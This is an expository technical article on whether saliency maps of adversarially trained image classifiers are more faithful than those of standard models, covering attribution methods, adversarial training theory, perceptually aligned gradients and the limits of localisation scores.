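# Evaluating saliency maps of adversarially robust models: the limits of perturbation tests and the alternatives

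## Saliency maps, faithfulness and adversarial training

A saliency map is an array of scores for how important each part of an input is to a model's output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the map is displayed as a heat map over the image, with higher scores shown brighter. Engineers use saliency maps to find out why a classifier chose a label and to catch classifiers that rely on spurious correlations in their training data. Saliency maps are also called attribution maps, and an attribution method computes one from a model and an input.

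Two classifiers can give the same photograph the same label but very different saliency maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained a standard model on unaltered images and a robust model on images with small alterations chosen to raise its error as much as possible. Both labelled the same test image correctly, but the standard model's map was a diffuse scatter of pixels, while the robust model's was sparser. Such sparser maps sometimes left out parts of the object's structure. Someone who has to choose one of these classifiers and answer for its decisions will want to know whether either map is right.

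Both maps may be right, because the two models are different functions even though they agree on this image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the standard model correctly labelled 90.9% of unaltered test images and 4.8% of images altered to fool it. The robust model correctly labelled 80.5% and 54.3%. Models that differ this much may well rely on different parts of the same picture. When their maps differ, the attribution method may have worked better on one model, or it may have worked equally well on both and shown a real difference, and inspecting the maps more closely will not show which.

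### Logits, confidence and gradients

A classifier turns an image $x$ into one number per class, called the logit and written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the class being explained, can change considerably without changing the order of pixel importance. For example, if a model with three classes gives logits of 4, 2 and 1, its confidence in the leading class is 84%. Halving every logit, for every image, lowers the confidence in this example to 63% but leaves the predictions unchanged. It also preserves the ranking of pixels by how strongly they affect the leading logit, because halving a function halves all its slopes.

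Those slopes make up the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input value. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates the gradient with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of a pixel's weight in $w$ gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image, a linear function approximates it, with weights equal to the gradient at that image. The approximation holds for tiny changes to the pixels and may fail badly for larger ones.

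It matters whether one differentiates the logit or the confidence. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit when they generated images typical of a class, since the probability of a class can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. Differentiating the softmax formula shows the same mixing in the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

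Every class contributes to the right-hand side, and the whole expression shrinks towards zero as the confidence approaches one.

### Attribution methods

The plain gradient method uses the size of the input gradient as the map. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colour channels. The gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, and a pixel can matter a great deal even if its gradient is small. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although only $x$ could have produced the output. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) therefore overstates what the map shows when it describes a high-scoring pixel as one the network is "looking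 at".

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, commonly a black image, to the actual input $x$. With $F$ for the model's output, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

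SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times over, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which are grids that record where in the image each learned feature is active. It averages the gradient of the class logit over each grid to get one weight per feature, takes the weighted sum of the grids, and sets negative values to zero. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper), so users enlarge it to the size of the image.

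*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) computes a saliency map without access to the model's internals. It darkens random regions of the image, runs the model on each masked copy, and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. The paper also proposed the deletion and insertion scores, which check a map by removing or restoring pixels in the order the map ranks them.

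Each of these procedures requires a choice that affects its maps. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background shows nothing on the ball. RISE needs a rule for drawing masks, and SmoothGrad needs a noise level. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and that which of two methods gave the correct map usually depends on which assumptions one prefers. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues that found large disagreements among six methods on four tasks, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

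### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which people tend to confuse even though a saliency map can have either without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, which for a saliency map means how accurately it shows what the model relies on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

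In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. A faithful saliency map for this classifier would therefore highlight the snow. A map that neatly highlighted the animal's ears and muzzle would look far better, but it would be wrong because the classifier didn't rely on those features.

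The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students said they trusted the classifier. After seeing explanations that marked the background, three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The group was small and the classifier was contrived, but the explanations were useful here because they showed a cue that a wolf detector obviously shouldn't use.

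Networks also learn similar shortcuts that nobody planted. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on image-search results in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles. Adding male nurses and female doctors to the training set raised accuracy on a more balanced test set from 82% to 90%. This is some evidence that the maps were faithful, though balancing the training set might have raised accuracy whatever the maps had shown.

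Ordinary classifiers use backgrounds too. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut the object out of photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and filled the hole with background. Six representative models still ranked the missing object's class first for 13.3% of the pictures on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. The best of the 35 models tested had the right class among its top five predictions about 40% of the time. When the object was instead kept and placed on a plain black, white or noise background, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. The models therefore rely mostly on the object but partly on its surroundings. A faithful map for an everyday photograph should often give some weight to the background, but the right amount isn't known beforehand.

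This is why comparing a saliency map with a human outline of the object cannot establish that the map is faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies partly on the road, a map that correctly highlights the road scores worse when compared with a box drawn around the car.

Human ratings have the same problem. Bhusal and colleagues had 65 graduate students with computer-vision experience rate plain-gradient maps on a five-point scale. When rating whether the explanation made them trust the classification, the students gave the robust model's maps an average of 3.08 and the standard model's 2.02. They clearly found the robust model's maps more plausible. Some participants complained that the standard model's maps highlighted irrelevant pixels, but they could only judge which pixels would have been irrelevant to them and had no way of knowing which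 were irrelevant to the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that looked like nonsense would at least have made the judge suspicious.

### Why the correct map is normally unknown

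Ground truth here means the correct saliency map, which depends on what the network learned in training. People compute saliency maps because they do not know what the network learned. A label such as "husky" is easier to check, because anyone can compare it with the animal in the photograph without knowing anything about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge its maps would not need them. Reference maps drawn by people also show what the model *should* use, which does not help explain a mistake.

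Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for the scattered pixels in a standard model's gradient map. The pixels might really be central to the model's decision, or the gradient might fluctuate sharply and meaninglessly at small scales. They favoured the second explanation, and showed that the partial derivatives for one pixel changed significantly between images that no human could tell apart. But because they had no ground truth, they judged the smoothed maps largely by eye, and chose a noise level of 10% to 20% of the pixel range because the results looked best there. Smoothing would be expected to produce cleaner maps whether it removed an error or accurate but ugly detail.

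Even full knowledge of the function would not always settle which map is correct, because that also depends on how "importance" is defined. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, since it sets the minimum all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects, which gives each number half the credit. They call a preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

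"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that every experiment considered for grading attribution methods failed to distinguish three causes of a bad result: artefacts from altering the image, a misbehaving model, and a misbehaving attribution method. The paper therefore turns to axioms such as completeness, which a method can be proved to satisfy once and for all. Axioms rule out some methods but don't determine a single map. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness with either a black or a grey baseline, and the two resulting maps can differ.

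Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. They suggest that researchers instead ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This question is more sensible, but answering it requires a metric whose scores are comparable across models.

### What adversarial training guarantees

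Ordinary training chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss, a measure of error, as small as possible on the training images. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside the average. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the bound most common for images, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

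Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution they come from and $\delta$ the alteration. The condition under the maximum limits the change in each pixel value to $\epsilon$. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed alteration, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of that loss over $\mathcal{D}$.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent. The procedure starts at a random point within the bound, shifts every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that leaves the allowed range, and repeats. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with $\epsilon = 8$, on a 0–255 pixel scale. Training then updates the weights on the altered images.

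If the worst-case loss around an image is close to zero, no alteration within the bound can change the prediction. Training achieves this for only some images. The CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Projected gradient descent may also miss the worst alteration. Restarts from 100,000 random points around each of several images ended at nearly the same loss, which makes a much worse alteration unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the adversarially trained model of Bhusal and colleagues classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 1.6% for the standard model.

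The training objective doesn't guarantee robustness to perturbations larger than $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with $\epsilon = 0.3$, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy fell sharply when attacks went slightly past that value. The same model held up well against quite large perturbations when the limit was on their Euclidean norm instead of on the change to each pixel. Robustness can thus extend beyond the perturbations used in training, but only experiments can show how far. It can't extend indefinitely, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image a uniform grey.

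Tests that check saliency maps by blanking out pixels make these larger changes. Replacing a white pixel with mid-grey moves it by about 128 steps out of 255, sixteen times the bound used in the CIFAR-10 training. The guarantee does not cover how a robust model's confidence will respond to that. The training objective also has no term for saliency maps. It constrains the loss near the training images, and the sparser gradients of robust models are a by-product.

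## Why robust models' saliency maps look better, and what localisation scores measure

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. Standard models' gradients looked like noise, while adversarially trained models' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would pick out. The researchers called these experiments exploratory and asked for a proper investigation. Several groups have since explained much of the effect, starting with linear classifiers because the mathematics is short.

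### The linear case

Take a classifier with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, that predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. Its input gradient is $w$ for every image, so the plain gradient map simply shows the sizes of the weights. The loss falls as the margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ grows, and the margin is positive when the prediction is right. Now let an adversary change every input value by up to $\epsilon$, which is the $\ell_\infty$ limit used in most adversarial training on images. The adversary does the most damage by pushing each value the full distance $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin. Each push costs $\epsilon |w_i|$, and the costs add up:

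$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\,\big(w \cdot (x + \delta)\big) = y\,(w \cdot x) - \epsilon \|w\|_1, \qquad \|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|$$

Training against this adversary therefore penalises the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, which in a linear model is also the $\ell_1$ norm of the saliency map.

An $\ell_1$ penalty favours concentrated weights. The weight vectors $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ both have Euclidean length 1, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 1 and 2, so an adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ limit can do twice as much damage to the second. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole alteration ($\ell_2$ training), the worst damage is $\epsilon \|w\|_2$, which is the same for both. In general, the worst damage is $\epsilon$ times the size of $w$, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the attack. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is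 $\ell_1$, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, calculated the average effect of one step of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training on the weights. They define a feature's strength as the average of $y x_i$ after centring, which measures how much the feature tends to agree with the label. If a group of features is independent of the others given the label, its weights shrink on average whenever the group's strength is below $\epsilon$, and they shrink faster the further the strength is below $\epsilon$. Standard training has no such cut-off and can leave sizeable weights on many weak features. The result carries over to Integrated Gradients because, in a linear model, the method gives zero attribution to any pixel with zero weight.

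They also proved that, for these one-layer models, the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on a saliency map, even though nobody explicitly adds that penalty to the objective. The map uses Integrated Gradients to attribute the change in loss between the image and an altered copy of it, and the penalty is the largest $\ell_1$ norm the map can have.

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a dataset to illustrate the consequence for the model. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted towards the label by a small amount $\eta$. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.04$, a classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one is right more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can change every value by 0.08 can reverse the shifts,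 which reduces this classifier's accuracy to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, and adversarial training finds a classifier with exactly these accuracies.

Both classifiers are linear, so their gradient maps are their weight vectors. The first map is faint and spread over 10,000 features, while the second is a single bright spot. Most people would probably prefer the second map, but both describe their classifiers exactly.

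### From linear models to networks

A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so the argument above doesn't apply directly. Chalasani and colleagues tested whether the sparsity still carries over. They measured the sparsity of Integrated Gradients maps with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few scores account for most of the total. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index by 0.081 over standard training and lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. Standard training with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the network's weights raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 points. On two tabular datasets, where the model was a logistic regression, the two approaches gave nearly equal gains (0.17 and 0.15 on a spam dataset). This fits the linear argument, because the weights of a logistic regression are the gradient up to a scale factor,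 so penalising either one penalises both. In a deep network, by contrast, an input gradient combines the weights of many layers.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a theorem for a class of non-linear models. These are two-layer ReLU networks, which have one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

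The labels are 0 and 1, and training on $n$ examples minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \epsilon_n \text{TV}_n(f) + \lambda_n R(\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $R$ is weight decay, half the sum of the squared weights. The middle term, a total variation, represents the adversary. It is the average over examples of the largest rise in $f$ (for class 0) or fall in $f$ (for class 1) that changing the input by at most $\epsilon_n$ can cause, divided by $\epsilon_n$. When $\epsilon_n$ is tiny, the network is nearly linear within the allowed range, so by the calculation for linear models, each rise or fall divided by $\epsilon_n$ is close to the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient.

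The theorem makes this precise as the dataset and the network grow and $\epsilon_n$ shrinks. Solutions of the training problem then approach a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it is one that minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \,\big(\mu_0(x) + \mu_1(x)\big)\, dx + \alpha\, [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ describe how the examples of each class are distributed. The first part is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the plain gradient map. The second is a measure of complexity called the Barron semi-norm, roughly the smallest weight decay with which an infinitely wide network can represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda_n / \epsilon_n$. For a linear $f$ the expression reduces to $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$, a penalty well known to produce sparse weights.

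The theorem's assumptions are fairly strong. The bound on adversarial perturbations must go to zero, but slowly compared with the growth of the data and the network (with $n$ hidden units, $\epsilon_n = n^{-1/3}$ works), and weight decay must shrink in proportion to this bound. The data must have continuous densities with no gaps in the region considered, and some function of finite complexity must reach the lowest loss. The theorem concerns exact or nearly exact minimisers, and in general only a subsequence of them converges. Most importantly, the objective matches adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it only for special loss functions, which don't include the usual cross-entropy loss. The theorem also doesn't cover deep networks. Lunk and colleagues have therefore proved sparsity for a close relative of the adversarial training used in practice, in a limit that practical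 training doesn't reach.

Their experiments suggest that the mechanism extends further. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which for a gradient $v$ with $d$ entries is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|v\|_1 / \|v\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

The index is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. Multiplying the gradient by a constant doesn't change the index, which matters because robust models also tend to have smaller gradients overall. For two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10 images, the index was 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 after training with the total-variation term. The gradients of deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also became sparser as $\epsilon$ grew, but with $\ell_2$ training on CIFAR-10 the index stayed about the same or fell slightly, as one would expect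 if the $\ell_1$ penalty causes the sparsity. "Sparse" is used loosely here, since most gradient entries are tiny but very few are exactly zero.

One of their toy examples shows where such sparsity can come from. In a central square of a two-dimensional dataset, both labels are equally likely at every point, so the data don't favour any particular class boundary there. With standard training, the boundary in the square oscillated wildly. With $\ell_\infty$ training, it ran mostly parallel to the axes, so the output near it depended on one coordinate at a time. With $\ell_2$ training, it ran roughly diagonally. The sparse gradients in the square correctly describe the $\ell_\infty$ model, but they come from the limit on the adversary's perturbations, not from the data.

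### Perceptually aligned gradients

Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because $\ell_2$ training also makes gradients look more like the image without making them sparser. Researchers call gradients that match what people see in an image "perceptually aligned". In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found them in models made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of the input. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse by training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients, and the classifiers became substantially more robust to attack.

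An early explanation again starts from a linear model. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define the alignment between an image and the gradient of a score $\Psi$ as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla \Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla \Psi(x)\|}$$

If $\Psi(x) = w \cdot x$, the alignment is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$, which is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. A linear model is therefore harder to attack at $x$ exactly when its gradient is better aligned with $x$. In a network, bias terms and curvature make the two quantities differ. Etmann and colleagues trained networks to different degrees of robustness by penalising large loss gradients. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose along with the median distance to the boundary, while on handwritten digits the alignment rose at first and then levelled off.

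They warn against treating alignment as interpretability. Where a digit image is black, its pixel values are zero, so the gradient there adds nothing to the product $x \cdot \nabla\Psi$. But the absence of a stroke can be good evidence (a 3 lacks the left-hand strokes of an 8). A map that correctly marked the empty area would have lower alignment, because the extra scores would increase the denominator without changing the numerator. Alignment is highest when the gradient is a copy of the image.

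Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more general account. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, but most settings of these numbers look like static. Real pictures lie near a much smaller curved surface, the data manifold. At a picture $x$ on the surface, one can split any small change $u$ into a part along the surface, which yields another realistic picture, and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it, which doesn't. A model is off-manifold robust to degree $\rho$ if its output $f$ responds little to the second part compared with its response to the whole:

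$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho$$

For small random noise, the change in output is nearly $\nabla f(x) \cdot u$. Substituting this into the fraction and averaging over the noise turns it into a statement about the gradient alone. With $P_x$ for the projection onto the directions along the surface,

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P_x \nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho$$

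The two conditions become equivalent, with the same $\rho$, as the noise shrinks to zero. A model that ignores unrealistic changes therefore has a gradient made up mostly of realistic ones, which look like parts of a picture to a person. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the surface with an autoencoder that gave it 128 directions at each CIFAR-10 picture. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length off that surface, so the static in a standard model's map isn't very surprising.

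Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that it still favours directions along the surface because of the rest of the loss. Realistic changes can turn a cat into a dog, so a model that stops responding to them loses accuracy. The loss on real pictures does not reward a response to unrealistic changes, so the model can stop responding to those without losing accuracy on real pictures. They do not claim to have proved this for deep networks.

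On CIFAR-10, they found the same three regimes with each of the several methods they used to make models robust. With weak robustness, the model is accurate but still responds to unrealistic changes to the image, and its gradients look noisy. In the middle regime, which they call Bayes-aligned after the ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities, the model responds much less to unrealistic changes but still responds to realistic ones, and its gradients look best. With excessive robustness, the model becomes insensitive to realistic changes as well, its accuracy drops steeply, and its gradients look worse again. To score appearance, they compared each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to change the pixels to make a picture more probable, using a similarity measure known to agree well with human judgement. The scores therefore measure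 plausibility, with the image generator used in place of the ideal classifier.

### What a cleaner gradient is evidence of

Backpropagation computes the input gradient exactly, apart from rounding error, for standard and robust models alike. (A ReLU network has kinks where the derivative doesn't exist, but a photograph almost never lands on one.) Both maps therefore correctly show how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, and the standard model's map is messy because its response is messy. A cleaner map from the same method shows that training changed the model, not that the method explains the robust model any better. As Srinivas and colleagues made their models more robust, the gradients went from noisy to image-like and back to poor, although each was the exact derivative of its model.

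The gradient describes how a model's output responds to infinitesimal changes, but people usually want to know which parts of the image the model relies on. The gradient helps with this only as far as the model stays roughly linear. If robust training extends that range, a robust model's gradient could be a more faithful guide to what the model relies on. Some evidence supports this. Etmann and colleagues predicted the distance to the decision boundary from the gradients alone. For each rival class, they divided the winning class's lead by the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients, then took the smallest result. On ImageNet, these predictions were fairly realistic compared with the distances that actual attacks found. The researchers also report that robustness and alignment were more closely related in more linear models.

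But one would have to measure directly how far from the image the gradient still predicts the logit, because one can't tell this from the map's appearance. One way is to alter images by increasing amounts and compare the actual change in the logit with the predicted change. The classifier that averages 10,000 weak features has a map that is as diffuse as possible, yet its gradient predicts the output perfectly at any distance.

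Clean maps aren't even specific to the class being explained. Lunk and colleagues computed gradients for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The standard model's maps were unstructured noise. The robust models' maps were sparser and more structured, much as they were for the correct class. Someone who saw only the "tennis ball" map could easily mistake its tidiness for evidence of a tennis ball. This is a single picture, but papers use pictures like it to argue that robust models give better explanations.

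### Localisation scores

Researchers who want a number instead of an impression often compare the map with a box that a person drew around the object. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, used the two standard scores of this kind. The pointing game takes the single highest-scoring pixel of the map and counts a success if it lies inside the box. Weakly supervised localisation keeps the pixels whose score exceeds a threshold, draws a box $A$ from them, and measures its overlap with the human box $B$ as intersection over union:

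$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The map succeeds if this overlap exceeds 0.5, so it can fail even when each box covers half of the other. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one sits 50 pixels to the side of the other, they share 5,000 of the 15,000 pixels they cover together, an overlap of one third. "Weakly supervised" means that the classifier was trained only on labels, not boxes.

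Nourelahi and colleagues state the assumption behind both scores, that the evidence the network uses lies on the object people marked. The scores use no other information about the network. An object detector that ignored the classifier would do very well on both.

A method that ignores the image can still score quite well on localisation, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and make it large. Nourelahi and colleagues, citing Choe and colleagues, report that a simple Gaussian blob reaches about 52% in weakly supervised localisation on ImageNet, so they left out images whose bounding box covers more than half the area. In the pointing game, if the box covers 40% of the image, a map with no information has a 40% chance of success, because a randomly chosen pixel falls inside the box that often. A localisation score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what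 a blob or a random pixel would score on the same images.

The threshold is another problem. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven attribution methods on a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or not. For 500 images, Aksoy scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, cut it off at a threshold, and computed the overlap between the remaining pixels and an outline of the lesion. Four of the methods scored as follows:

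| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores over whole regions of the image. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the wolves and huskies, also scores regions. Its overlap in this experiment didn't depend on the threshold, but its rank among the seven methods rose from fourth at a threshold of 0.3 to second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. The maps and the network were the same at each threshold.

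Aksoy writes in the abstract that rankings shift by "over 200 percentage points", but that figure describes the score of plain Integrated Gradients relative to its own average over thresholds. The method came last at all three thresholds in the table, so its rank didn't change. The substantive finding is the reversal between LIME and XRAI, which comes from one standard network and one kind of image.

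Aksoy proposes computing the overlap at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and taking the area under the resulting curve. This avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold, but the result still depends on how the scores are spread out. Squaring every score in a map that runs from 0 to 1 keeps the pixels in the same order, yet fewer of them exceed each threshold, so the area changes. The area also varies with the size of the object, with Grad-CAM averaging 0.046 on small lesions and 0.171 on large ones.

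Aksoy did not test robust models, but the result raises a concern about comparing them with standard ones. Since $\ell_\infty$ training concentrates the gradient in fewer pixels, a fixed threshold will generally keep a different share of the robust model's map than of the standard model's. This difference alone can raise or lower the overlap, even if both maps rank the object's pixels above the background equally well.

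### From landing on the object to faithfulness

To test whether a map that lands on the object reports what the model uses, one needs a measure of what the model uses that doesn't come from a map. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, had people outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes, a dataset called RIVAL10. They then added random noise either to the object or to the background and recorded the accuracy in each case. With $a_{fg}$ for accuracy under noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ for accuracy under noise on the background and $\bar{a}$ for the mean of the two, relative foreground sensitivity is

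$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2 \min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean accuracy, and is meant to allow comparisons between models that tolerate noise to different degrees. If a model is 60% accurate with noise on the object and 80% accurate with noise on the background, the gap is 20 points out of a possible 60, and the RFS is 0.33. A higher value means the model depends more on the object.

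The adversarially trained models, all ResNets trained with $\ell_2$ attacks, had the lowest RFS of any group, much lower than standard ResNets. All models were more than 90% accurate on the unaltered images, so a difference in basic ability probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers also computed Grad-CAM maps and measured their overlap with the outlined objects. The average overlap was similar across models, even though the models differed a good deal in how much they depended on the object.

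That is fairly direct evidence against inferring faithfulness from localisation, but it is limited. The comparison used Grad-CAM, and plain gradients might have shown the difference. Pixel noise is also artificial, and dividing by the largest possible gap may not fully correct for how differently robust and standard models react to it. The result doesn't depend on noise alone, though, because robust ResNets were again among the models that lost the most accuracy when the researchers made the backgrounds grey instead.

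The same data contain real cases like Petsiuk and colleagues' example of a car on the road, where a map may lose points for correctly showing that the model relies on the background. Moayeri and colleagues sorted the images by how little the map favoured the object over the background, and found maps that highlighted water for ships and twigs for birds. For these two classes, noise on the background also often harmed models' performance more than noise on the object.

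### Do robust models rely more on the object?

Robust models' saliency maps may also look cleaner because the models rely more on the object itself. Adversarial training removes weak, brittle features, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, and perhaps what remains is mostly the object. This could well be true of some models, but it needs evidence other than the maps, whose accuracy is in dispute. If robust models do rely more on the object, every reasonable attribution method should place their evidence on the object more often, but Nourelahi and colleagues found a significant advantage only with gradient-based methods.

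The natural test is to change the background behind an object and see how the predictions change. ImageNet-9, a dataset with nine broad classes, includes pictures made for this test. In one set, each object has a new background taken from another picture of the same class, and in another set the background comes from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first set to the second, called the background gap, measures how much a model relies on backgrounds that match the class. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), a model trained on pictures with random backgrounds had 17.3% higher accuracy on such pictures than a model trained on the originals, and its saliency maps highlighted more of the object. The accuracy gain was independent evidence that the model had changed in the way its maps suggested.

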